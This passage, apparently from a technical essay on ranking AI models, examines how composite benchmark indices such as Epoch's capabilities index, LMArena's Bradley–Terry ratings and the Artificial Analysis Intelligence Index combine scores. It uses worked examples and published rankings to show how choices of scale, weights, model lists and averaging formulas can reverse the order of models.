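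There are two ways to prevent the reversal. One is to give all benchmarks the same slope. Models tested on the same benchmarks are then ranked by their plain average, and the fitted scale is useful only for filling gaps in the results. The other is to estimate the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes once and then freeze them, so that a model's estimated ability depends only on its own results. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for fields such as maths and software engineering that are calculated this way, using benchmark values from the general index. Other models can affect these scores only when Epoch AI re-estimates the general index.

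### Why Epoch's method is not a weighted sum

The result about slope-weighted sums doesn't carry over to the fitting method in Ho and colleagues' paper. Leaving aside the penalty for extreme values, least squares sets each model's ability so that

α₁p₁(1 − p₁)(s₁ − p₁) + … + αₙpₙ(1 − pₙ)(sₙ − pₙ) = 0

The extra factor p(1 − p) is largest when the predicted score is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 0% or 100%. A benchmark therefore counts most for models with predicted scores near 50% on it, and the weights differ between models. Even with equal slopes, the order can differ from that of the plain sum. It now also depends on the benchmarks' difficulties, which gives other models a second way to influence it.

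In a constructed example, an easy benchmark has a frozen difficulty of 0, a hard one has a frozen difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 95 on the easy benchmark and 40 on the hard one, and model Y scores 88 and 44.

| | Model X | Model Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 135 | 132 | X |
| Ability by maximum likelihood | 2.66 | 2.56 | X |
| Ability by least squares | 2.61 | 2.70 | Y |
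| Ability by least squares after both score 10 on a third benchmark | 1.38 | 1.32 | X |

Least squares puts Y ahead because both models are near the top of the easy benchmark's curve, where a difference in scores has little effect on the estimates. Y's four-point lead on the hard benchmark therefore outweighs X's seven-point lead on the easy one. In the last row, both models also do badly on a third benchmark, with a difficulty of 2. This shared result lowers both estimates to a range where the easy benchmark counts slightly more than the hard one, and X overtakes Y.

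This violates common-addition independence for much the same reason the h-index does. The value of a result depends on the rest of the record. Maximum likelihood with frozen slopes avoids the problem because a shared result adds the same amount to both models' weighted sums.

The current index no longer uses least squares for its general score, so these particular numbers may not reverse the order there. But under a beta distribution too, a score's effect on the estimate depends on where the model sits on the curve, and no fixed set of weights reproduces the order. A model's estimate also still depends on other models' data. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that new data may slightly shift the values of models "whose data have not changed", and a slight shift is enough to reverse the order of two models a few tenths of a point apart.

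Another weakness, which Ho and colleagues mention, is that the fit counts a benchmark roughly twice if someone splits it into two halves of similar difficulty. In the example of A and B with equal slopes, splitting the second benchmark changes the sums from 130 and 128 to 180 and 196, so B overtakes A although no answers have changed. The plain average has the same problem. Fitting individual questions would avoid it, but Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because question-level results are often unavailable.

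### Does one number describe a model's ability?

This approach assumes that one number can describe a model well enough to predict its results on tests it hasn't taken. Ho and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the actual scores. On average, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so the percentages probably overstate how well it predicts results on new tests.

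METR's time horizons provide a harder test, because they were not among the inputs. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit the relationship between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm. Results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to add information. FrontierMath alone accounted for 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

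*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are. To check the index against a different kind of evidence, the paper compared it with ratings from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where users vote on models' answers. Across 53 models, the correlation between the index and the ratings was 0.934 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.962), and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.918.

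This is good evidence that the index can tell a weak model from a strong one, but much weaker evidence about close pairs. Models have improved so quickly that almost any two measures of quality will correlate across several generations. If the two scores are roughly jointly normal, even a rank correlation of 0.918 means that they order about one pair of models in eight differently. Gringras and Salahshoor also planned to compare the index with three versions that weight its groups of benchmarks differently, which would have been more informative about reversals, but they don't report the results.

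They list three kinds of model that the index may misplace. If a model specializes in coding, its other results dilute its main strength. A model adapted for medicine or law may score low because the index doesn't directly test those fields. Some older models may score too low because nobody retested them with comparable effort after reasoning modes arrived.

Ho and colleagues found signs of specialisation in their own data. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted there. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation. The first is close to general ability. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined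 with weak vision and maths.

Specialisation weakens the case for using a fitted scale to correct for unequal coverage. The scale adjusts for how difficult a model's tests were, but not for their subject. If a model is unusually good at coding and most of its results are on coding benchmarks, its estimated ability will be too high, and it may fall behind a rival once someone tests it on images. A or B in the opening example could be such a model. The fitted scale puts B ahead because B did better on the two shared tests, and accepting that ranking means assuming that B would also do better on the other six.

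The links between tests also have to be strong enough. Anthropic has an internal version of the index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the internal and external data.

### Ratings from users' votes

LMArena also uses a fitted scale, but has no fixed set of tests. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe how the site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. If models x and y have ratings θx and θy, the probability that a user prefers x is

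1 / (1 + e^(−(θx − θy)))

This is the formula of the Epoch Capabilities Index with a slope of 1 and the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty. A model rated one unit higher than its opponent should win 73% of the votes. The advantage is again that models don't all have to face the same opponents, since a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one.

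LMArena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so it weights each vote by the inverse of how often that pair appears, which makes all pairs count equally. In the best fit, the sum of a model's predicted win rates against all the others then equals the sum of its actual win rates. The predicted sum rises with the rating, so ranking models by rating gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

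This is the mean win rate again, with users in place of benchmarks, and other models can affect it in the same way. If we treat Zhang and Hardt's nine tasks as nine equally large groups of users, models 1 and 2 have equal ratings until model 4 joins, after which model 2 is ahead. If the votes fitted the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, adding a model would not change the gap between two other models' ratings, which would depend only on how often one beats the other. Reversals become possible when a single rating per model can't reproduce all the win rates.

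### Different users, identical ratings

Haghtalab and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for LMArena because it treats all votes as coming from one average user. They give an example with six models, a to f, and two populations of users.

In the first population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second population has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking, chosen so that in every pair, 60% of users again prefer the model with the earlier letter. Both populations therefore produce the same votes and the same ratings, with a first and f last.

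Suppose people try only the top three models on the leaderboard. In the second population, every user's favourite is a, b or c, so everyone finds their favourite. In the first, 40% of users find only the three models they like least, while their favourite, f, is in last place.

Mean win rate and pairwise majority also give the same result for both populations, because they use only the share of users who prefer one model to another. Telling the populations apart requires asking the same users about several pairs, to learn how each user's preferences fit together.

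Haghtalab and colleagues propose an alternative based on a condition called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first population, the list of a, b and c is not stable, because 40% of users prefer f to all three and the limit is a third. Any ranking whose top-k list is stable for every k must put f among the top three.

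They designed two methods for producing such rankings. One has a weak mathematical guarantee. It allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 64 times the 1/k limit, so it rules nothing out for a leaderboard with 64 models or fewer. Both methods did much better in simulations based on 20 leading models and about 140,000 LMArena votes, where their rankings were stable throughout. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated stability for the top four and top five when simulated users within a group had very similar tastes, and for the top five when their tastes were somewhat more varied.

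The simulated users fell into 20 groups according to the kind of prompt they wrote, such as coding or creative writing, and each group's typical ranking came from real votes on such prompts. Real users may not divide so neatly, since the same person may ask for both code and poems. The simulations show that the ratings could fail to reflect the preferences of sizeable groups, but not how many people this affects on the actual site.

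A stable ranking also means something different from a ranking by quality. In the first population, it puts model f above at least three models that 60% of users prefer to f, because model a already satisfies that majority. The position of f therefore depends on which models rank above it, which violates IIA by design. This makes sense for a leaderboard that people use as a shortlist, but it would give the wrong answer to anyone who wants to know which of two models most users prefer.

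## Whether points on different benchmarks are comparable units

How a composite index can validly combine benchmark scores depends on the kind of scale they use. Adding scores assumes we know how much a point on one benchmark is worth relative to a point on another. Multiplying them requires only that each benchmark has a true zero, and ranking models on each benchmark separately requires only that a higher score is better.

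### What different scales allow

Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, call a statement about measurements meaningful if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the unit. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives an example of a meaningless statement, a weatherman's claim that it was twice as warm after the temperature rose from 20 to 40 degrees Fahrenheit. In Celsius, the same rise is from −6.7 to 4.4, which is not a doubling.

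Temperature has an **interval scale**, so we may change both its zero and its unit by replacing every value x with ax + b, where a is above zero. This preserves how differences compare but can change ratios. Mass and time have a **ratio scale**, with a fixed zero, so we may only replace x with ax, which preserves ratios. On an **ordinal scale**, we may relabel values in any way that keeps their order, and this can change even which of two averages is higher. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* describes two groups with ratings from 1 to 5. Relabelling the ratings as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200 reverses the order of the groups' averages, putting the second group ahead by 101 to 100.

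The economists Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, show why the formula has to suit the scale. Each litre of water A contains 0.08 milligrams of phosphorus and 0.12 grams of suspended solids, and each litre of water B contains 0.14 milligrams and 0.09 grams. Adding the two numbers gives 0.20 for A and 0.23 for B, so B looks dirtier. With the solids in milligrams too, the sums are 120.08 and 90.14, and A looks dirtier. Multiplying the numbers makes B dirtier in both cases, since the products are 0.0096 and 0.0126 with the solids in grams, and 9.6 and 12.6 with them in milligrams. Temperatures are better suited to averages than to products. Converting both cities' temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit can't change whether their average rose, but it can change whether their product did.

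AI evaluators use several kinds of scale. An Elo rating, which summarises wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, is on an interval scale, because only differences between ratings affect the predicted results. Task length, measured in human working time, is on a ratio scale. Success rates appear to need no choice of unit, and most of the dispute is about whether that is true.

### Ratios to a reference model

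One remedy for differing units is to divide every score by a reference model's score on the same benchmark. In a constructed example, the order of the models then depends on which one is the reference.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average of ratios to A | Average of ratios to B | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 1 | 1.08 | 20 |
| Model B | 20 | 24 | 1.3 | 1 | 21.9 |

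B's scores divided by A's are 2 and 0.6, which average 1.3. A's scores divided by B's are 0.5 and 1.67, which average 1.08. The reference model always averages 1, so each model wins when the other is the reference. Dividing by the reference model's scores gives more weight to benchmarks where that model scores low. With A as the reference, a point on benchmark 1 counts four times as much as a point on benchmark 2, but with B it counts only 1.2 times as much.

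The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. Dividing a benchmark's scores by a constant divides every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so B leads by a factor of 1.095 with either reference.

This problem is old in computer engineering, where testers time machines on a set of programs and often divide each time by a reference machine's time on the same program. Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that the arithmetic mean of these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them.

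Smith (1988) replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that the geometric mean is consistent, but "consistently wrong". For Smith, one computer is faster than another if it finishes the same work in less time, so total time is the true measure. Smith applied this test to an example from Fleming and Wallace's article in which two programs have weights of 60% and 40%.

| | Time on program 1 | Time on program 2 | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
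|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Processor Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Processor Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Y is the slowest processor by average time and the fastest by geometric mean. Smith solves the problem of reference machines by adding up the times before dividing by the reference machine's total, so the division cannot change the order.

For speeds, such as operations per second, Smith recommends the harmonic mean instead of the arithmetic mean, because the harmonic mean equals total work divided by total time. The arithmetic mean of speeds can be worse than the geometric mean. In Smith's example, one computer takes 1 second for one program and 1,000 seconds for another equally large one, while a second computer takes 20 seconds for each. The first computer has ten times the arithmetic mean speed but takes 25 times as long to finish both programs.

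Among later writers, Lizy John also argued for suitably weighted arithmetic and harmonic means, while John Mashey defended the geometric mean for suites such as SPEC's processor benchmarks because he considered their programs a sample for estimating relative performance. On that view, the total time for the suite has no special importance, since nobody's real workload consists of running it.

AI benchmarks resemble Mashey's case, because answering a thousand exam questions isn't part of anyone's daily work. Still, Smith was right to ask what total an average represents. In the reference-model example, the plain average puts A ahead by 25 to 22. If the scores are percentages of tasks solved, and a user needs both kinds of task equally often, A will solve more of that user's tasks and the geometric mean gives the wrong ranking.

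Another problem with the geometric mean is that its ranking of two models can change when we count failures instead of successes, though this is as harmless as a change of unit, which doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose one model succeeds on 98% and 50% of the tasks in two benchmarks, and another on 90% and 60%. The geometric means of their success rates are 70% and 73.5%, so the second model ranks higher. The geometric means of their failure rates are 10% and 20%, so the first ranks higher. With the plain average, the second model is ahead by one point whether we count successes or failures.

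### Stretching scores to the observed range

Another common remedy is to rescale each benchmark's scores so that the lowest observed score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The next constructed example starts with three models and then adds model D.

| | Raw scores | Stretched, without D | Average | Stretched, with D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60, 50 | 1, 0.81 | 0.90 | 1, 0.81 | 0.90 |
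| Model B | 50, 62 | 0.50, 1 | 0.75 | 0.83, 1 | 0.92 |
| Model C | 40, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.67, 0 | 0.33 |
| Model D | 0, 40 | | | 0, 0.65 | 0.32 |

D is worse than A and B on both benchmarks, yet adding it puts B ahead of A. Without D, scores on the first benchmark span only 20 points, so A's ten-point lead there is half the range. D's zero extends the range to 60 points and shrinks the lead to a sixth of it. B's 12-point lead on the second benchmark is 0.19 of the range there, with or without D. This violates IIA, and a model that scored zero only because it ignored the required answer format would have the same effect. Another popular method, expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the benchmark's average, also reverses A and B in this example.

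Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, makes the same criticism of environmental indices, because the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation can all change when new data arrive. Welsch also remarks that IIA hardly matters for a fixed list, such as a set of countries. It matters more for leaderboards, which gain new models all the time.

Fixing the two ends of the range in advance prevents this reversal, but Welsch notes that the choice of ends is always somewhat arbitrary. If both benchmarks run from 0 to 100, B leads A by 56 to 55. If the evaluators instead start the first benchmark at 40, for example because guessing alone earns that much, A leads by 41.7 to 39.3.

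### Which indices survive a change of scale

In *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004), Ebert and Welsch asked which indices give the same ranking under every permitted change of scale. Their variables measure environmental quality, but the same mathematics applies to benchmark scores. The index must be continuous, so that tiny changes in the scores never overturn a clear lead. Weak monotonicity requires that a model with higher scores on all benchmarks ranks higher. Strong monotonicity requires this even if the model is better on only one benchmark and equal on the rest. Separability, a condition from Debreu's theorem, requires that benchmarks on which two models score the same don't affect their order.

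| Permitted changes | Meaningful indices |
|---|---|
| Each benchmark's zero and unit, separately | With weak monotonicity, only a ranking by one single benchmark; with strong monotonicity, none |
| Each benchmark's zero separately, the unit only for all together | Weighted sums |
| Zero and unit, only for all together | With strong monotonicity and separability, weighted sums; without separability, some more complicated forms too |
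| Each benchmark's unit separately, with a fixed zero | Weighted geometric means, for positive scores |
| The unit only for all together, with a fixed zero | Any index whose order survives multiplying all scores by the same number; with strong monotonicity and separability, only the family below |

The family in the last row has the formula (w₁x₁ʳ + … + wₙxₙʳ)^(1/r). It includes the arithmetic mean (r = 1), the harmonic mean (r = −1) and the geometric mean (the limit as r approaches zero).

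The first row is the most damaging for composite scores, and two benchmarks are enough to show why. Suppose A leads on the first benchmark and B on the second. By choosing each benchmark's zero and unit freely, we can turn any such pair of leads into any other, such as 1 and 50 into 50 and 1. The sizes of the leads therefore can't affect the ranking, so every such conflict must have the same outcome. That outcome can't be a tie, because B could then improve slightly on both benchmarks, still trail A on the first, and still tie with A. The improved B would then tie with the original B, despite scoring higher on both benchmarks. So the model that leads on one particular benchmark must win every conflict, however small its lead. By continuity, the other benchmark can't even break ties, which contradicts strong monotonicity. This is Arrow's dictatorship again, even though the index started from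 full scores and not just ranks.

Welsch adds that an index cannot be meaningful if it depends on both an interval-scale variable and a ratio-scale variable. Some water quality indices do this by combining temperature with amounts of pollutants.

These results assume that the weights stay fixed when the units change. Recording the maths scores out of 20 reversed the order of models A and B in the small score matrix, but multiplying the weight of maths by five would have restored it. Adding scores is therefore justified when something outside the data fixes the conversion rate. Welsch's example is the over-fertilisation of water, where a tonne of phosphorus does about as much harm as ten tonnes of nitrogen, so we can convert one into the other and add them in any unit. AI evaluators have no such conversion between, for example, exam questions and software repairs. Giving the tests equal weights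 is therefore a claim about what a point on each test is worth, and it has a meaning only once the units are fixed.

### How Artificial Analysis sets its units

The current Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, with each category worth 25%. The table gives the weights from the index's methodology and the best scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when it launched version 5 in October.

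| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects | 15% | 1812 Elo |
| | AutomationBench-AA, office workflows across several apps | 5% | 78% |
| | GDP.pdf, questions on long professional documents | 5% | 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software projects | 15% | 46% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0, computer tasks in a text terminal | 10% | 67% |
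| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows | 15% | 63% |
| | CritPt v2, a hard subset of physics problems | 10% | 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers | 48 (net score, with a penalty for false answers) |
| | HLE-Diamond, expert-level exam questions | 10% | 68% |

AA-Briefcase is scored differently from the other benchmarks. AI judges compare models' work in pairs for quality of analysis and presentation, and also check it against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis converts the criteria results into simulated matches and combines them with the pairwise comparisons into one Elo rating, on a scale where GPT-5.5 at medium effort has 1000. The rating enters the index as (Elo − 500)/2000, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. A rating of 1812 therefore counts as 65.6%.

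Because AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode have the same weight, this formula makes 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase count as much as five percentage points on FrontierCode. If a model leads another by 100 Elo points, trails it by six percentage points on FrontierCode and equals it elsewhere, it ranks lower. With a range of 1,600 Elo points instead of 2,000, it would rank higher. Artificial Analysis says that it may update these parameters as models improve. Moving both ends of the range by the same amount would not change the order, except for models at the limits, but changing the width could reverse it.

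Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model. New models can still shift older models' ratings, as on any fitted scale, but the index doesn't use the shifted ratings, so a new model can't reverse the order of two models already on the list. The range is also fixed, so an unusually good or bad new model can't stretch it the way model D did and cause a reversal.

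The drawback is that models added on different dates have ratings based on different comparisons. Suppose model X joins the list with a rating of 1400, and later comparisons lower its rating to 1340. Model Y then joins with 1360, and is 0.2 index points ahead of X on everything else. The index still uses 1400 for X, which gives X an advantage of 0.3 points on AA-Briefcase and puts it ahead by 0.1 overall. With current ratings for both, Y would be ahead by 0.35. Frozen and current ratings do diverge in practice. Raschka (2026), who recalculates category scores for an online gallery of model designs, warns that they may not average to the official total, partly because the published AA-Briefcase rating can change after the freeze.

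Freezing therefore keeps new models from affecting older ones, but the order can still depend on which models were on the list when each one joined. Rating every new model only against the same fixed set of past submissions would solve both problems until new models beat all of those submissions. The comparison could then no longer distinguish between the new models.

### Is a percentage point the same everywhere?

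A defender of averaging can reply that most of the index consists of success rates, which already share a unit. Zero means no tasks solved and 100% means all of them, so 46% can't be arbitrarily rescaled to 9.2. If no change of scale is permitted, Ebert and Welsch's restrictions don't apply. When the weights match how often a user needs each kind of task, the average is also the share of that user's tasks that the model would complete. This interpretation is the counterpart of Smith's total time, and I think it is the best argument for adding scores.

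The argument depends on the weights matching someone's actual work. Artificial Analysis describes its tasks as reflecting real-world usage, but its weights of exactly 25% for each of four categories are evidently a judgement about importance. A user with a different mix of tasks would need different weights.

The other objection is that a point on a hard test is not equivalent to a point on an easy one. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 to GPT-6 Astra's 57. It was four points ahead on FrontierCode (46% to 42%) and four behind on Terminal-Bench-Science (59% to 63%). The two evaluations have equal weights, so these differences cancel. The FrontierCode lead is about five of 132 software changes, and the Terminal-Bench-Science deficit is about three of 70 research workflows. The percentages don't show that these are equal achievements. Dividing each score by the best score on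 that evaluation would make Opus's lead 8.7 points and its deficit 6.3.

The choice of questions also changes the unit, because a success rate has a natural zero and maximum only for a given set of questions. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. If two models always solve those 30, leaving them out multiplies the gap between their scores by 70/40, or 1.75, while the benchmark's weight stays at 10%. For example, if they score 60% and 70% on the remaining 40 problems, they would score 77.1% and 82.9% on all 70. If the first model leads by seven points on HLE-Diamond, which has the same weight, and they are equal elsewhere, it ranks above the second when all 70 problems count and below it when only the 40 do. Both models solve all the omitted problems, so removing them arguably shouldn't change the order.

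A fitted scale gives a data-based exchange rate between benchmarks, since it estimates how much ability a gain on each one requires. A stable ranking of models is not enough to justify that rate, because it depends on the distances between models, which are less reliable than their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used such a scale, built from 4,605 benchmark scores, to measure how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for quality. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, hardly changed the order of the models, with an agreement of 0.998 between the two rankings. But it changed the distances enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline fall of 0.73.

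When no exchange rate is defensible, Welsch suggests calculating many indices with different units and formulas and reporting how often each order occurs. For example, if model A scores (10, 40) and model B scores (20, 24), A ranks higher by the plain average and by the average ratio to B's scores, while B ranks higher by the geometric mean and by the average ratio to A's scores. A leaderboard that published only one of these results would hide how the order depends on the method.

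## How often published AI rankings reverse

Measuring how often an aggregation rule reverses the order of two models on real results requires changing only one thing at a time (the scale of a benchmark, the list of models, the tests or the averaging formula). Few published comparisons do this.

### Changing the scale of a benchmark

Zhang and Hardt studied seven collections of tasks that rank models by average score. They include GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older tests of language understanding, and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They asked how far each ranking could move if someone replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's score s on the task becomes, on average,

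αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score that random answers produce. Since p is the same for every model, the noise multiplies every gap on that task by α. In an overall average, it affects the order exactly as multiplying the task's weight by α would.

Zhang and Hardt let α fall to 0.01 or lower and used an algorithm to search for the mixture of noise levels that disturbs the overall ranking most. Their results are therefore close to the worst case, though the algorithm may miss it.

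They compared this sensitivity with diversity, which measures how much the tasks disagree. Their measure uses each model's average rank across tasks. If all tasks give the same order, the average ranks are as far apart as possible and diversity is 0. If the tasks rank models at random, the average ranks are nearly equal and diversity is close to 1. The table shows three of the seven collections, with the largest move converted into a number of places in the ranking.

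| | Models | Diversity | Pairs that swap | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of swapped pairs and 0.77 with the largest move. Some trade-off of this kind is bound to exist, because a model that beats another on every task stays ahead whatever the weights, and tasks that rank models similarly produce many such pairs. The experiment adds a measure of the effect's size.

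The 54% figure depends on letting one task count at least a hundred times as much as another, which nobody would propose. When Zhang and Hardt limited the ratio to ten to one, the largest move still ranged from 18% to 71% of the longest possible one. Their results for a two-to-one limit are the most useful, since reasonable people could easily disagree that much about weights. The worst noise within that limit swapped 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model by about 45 places.

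These models all date from before May 2024, and the Open LLM Leaderboard had few restrictions on entry. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on their use of financial data tools and averaged nine metrics. Three metrics run from 0 to 1. An AI judge grades the other six from 1 to 5, and the published averages match those obtained by dividing these grades by five, so the worst grade counts as 0.2. Rescaling the grades so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 would make each grade point count a quarter more. Recalculating the averages this way for this reference left all 13 models in the same order. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because it tested only one modest change and didn't search for the change that would alter the order most.

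### Changing the list of models

Zhang and Hardt also tested eleven collections that rank models by mean win rate, all from BigCode, HELM or HEIM. They ranked the top fifth of the models among themselves, then searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would change that ranking most. In more than half of the collections, at least one top model moved at least half the possible distance. On HEIM's automatic ratings of how attractive images are, 40% of the pairs of top models swapped order.

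These percentages sound worse than they are because HEIM has only 26 models. The top fifth is five models, which form ten pairs, so 40% of the pairs is four. The link with diversity was also weaker here, with correlations of 0.61 for swapped pairs and 0.50 for the largest move. Zhang and Hardt suggest that missing scores, which they had to estimate, may partly explain this. In the 44 of 57 exam subjects where Gordienko and colleagues found flips, adding one model was enough to cause each flip.

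The FinTrace scores allow a small check on newer models. Ranking the 13 models by wins on the nine metrics, instead of by average, keeps the top eight in order but reverses the order of the next three. The table gives the published averages and the wins counted for this reference. The three leaders in the last column are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| | Average | Wins | Wins without the three leaders |
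|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.585 | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.572 | 32 | 32 |
| OSS-120B | 0.559 | 34 | 31 |

OSS-120B holds its position because of step efficiency, a metric that rewards short solutions. On that metric it beats 11 of the 12 other models, including all three leaders, which beat it on every other metric. Removing the leaders costs it three wins and puts it behind GPT-5-mini, which loses none because it never beat them. Near the top, Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 90 wins to 87, but removing only Gemini 3.1 Pro leaves them tied at 82. So current models can change places under mean win rate for the same reason as the older ones, although the wins here are counted across metrics on one benchmark, not across separate benchmarks.

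### Changing the tests

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index repeatedly in 2026. Comparing the same models' ranks before and after a revision can show whether their order reversed, but most revisions changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a reversal.

| Version | Tests | Weights | Grading and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | Three replaced | Four equal categories | |
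| 4.1, June | Three upgraded, one removed | Changed | One Elo scale reset |
| 4.1.1, August | One updated | | New AI graders |
| 4.2, September | Two added, one removed | Changed | Elo scales reset, grading errors fixed |
| 4.3, September | One upgraded, one replaced | Unchanged | |
| 5, October | Several added, removed or upgraded | Changed | |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 changed places in version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gave Gemini 73 points and Opus 70. In January 2026, Gemini scored 48 and Opus 49, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google...* Version 4.0 replaced MMLU-Pro (an exam), AIME 2025 (a maths contest) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test) with AA-Omniscience, CritPt and GDPval-AA, which tests professional work.

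This reversal does not violate common-addition independence, which concerns only new results that are the same for both models. Suppose one test replaces another with the same weight v, and everything else stays fixed. Model A's lead over model B then changes by

v × (A's lead on the new test − A's lead on the old test)

The models' order cannot reverse if they tie on both tests, because the change is zero. If they differ on either, the index has gained or lost evidence about which is better, so a new order may be reasonable.

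Both situations occurred in version 4.0. The two models had tied on MMLU-Pro at 90%, so dropping that test cannot have reversed their order if the other tests kept their relative weights. They differed on AA-Omniscience, which enters the index as two scores worth 6.25% each. One score is accuracy, and the other falls as the model gives more wrong answers instead of declining to answer. The next table uses the rates VentureBeat reported.

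| | Accuracy | Avoiding false answers | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 12% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 42% | 5.3 |

Opus gained 1.2 points on Gemini here, about as much as its whole lead. If accuracy alone had received the full 12.5% weight, Gemini would have gained 1.4 points on Opus, enough to stay in first place even after allowing for rounding. Adding a new test to the index was therefore only part of the cause. The separate decision about how heavily to penalize false answers was enough to determine which model ranked first.

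Later revisions reversed other pairs. A list dated June 7 in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* has Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 53.8 to 51.5. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1, which had DeepSeek ahead by 44 to 42. The June 7 list doesn't give DeepSeek's reasoning setting, so its two scores may come from different configurations. In August, programmer Simon Willison's *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* put a newer DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna by 53 to 52. By version 4.3, Luna was ahead by 38 to 36.

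These examples show that revisions reverse the order of some models, but they are little help in estimating how often, because anyone who searches two lists for a swap will find one among the closest pairs. The comparison around version 4.1 gives a rough frequency. Six models have a score in both the June 7 list and the launch announcement: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M3 and the two that swapped. Of their 15 pairs, one reversed, one became a tie and 13 kept their order.

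Two of the revisions make it easier to separate causes. Version 4.1.1 introduced new AI graders and an updated version of one test. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most models moved by less than a point and that the same models stayed at the top. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 changed the most, rising 2.7 points, which is enough to overtake several close competitors even though the model itself was the same.

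Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second in the version of its index before 4.3, with Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.3 kept the weights but changed two tests worth 15% of the index. Fable and Astra then scored 53 each, and Sol scored 47. Astra led Sol by 19.2 percentage points on the new Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for 10% of the index, so this test supplied 1.9 of the six points between them. It also added 0.7 points to Astra's score relative to Fable's. The new results can account for the change without new weights.

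Version 5 again changed both the tests and their weights. Artificial Analysis now lists Astra at 57, four points more than in version 4.3. That score is not comparable with another model's 53 from September, which is why Raschka's gallery records the date of its scores.

### Changing the averaging formula

Cao and colleagues recalculated their FinTrace ranking from the same results using different formulas, so any reversal must come from the formula. They left out each metric in turn, gave the four groups of metrics equal weights, and replaced the mean with the median. They compared the rankings by Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The lowest correlation was 0.974. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and reversing one pair gives a correlation of 76/78, or 0.974, so no alternative formula can have reversed more than one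 pair.

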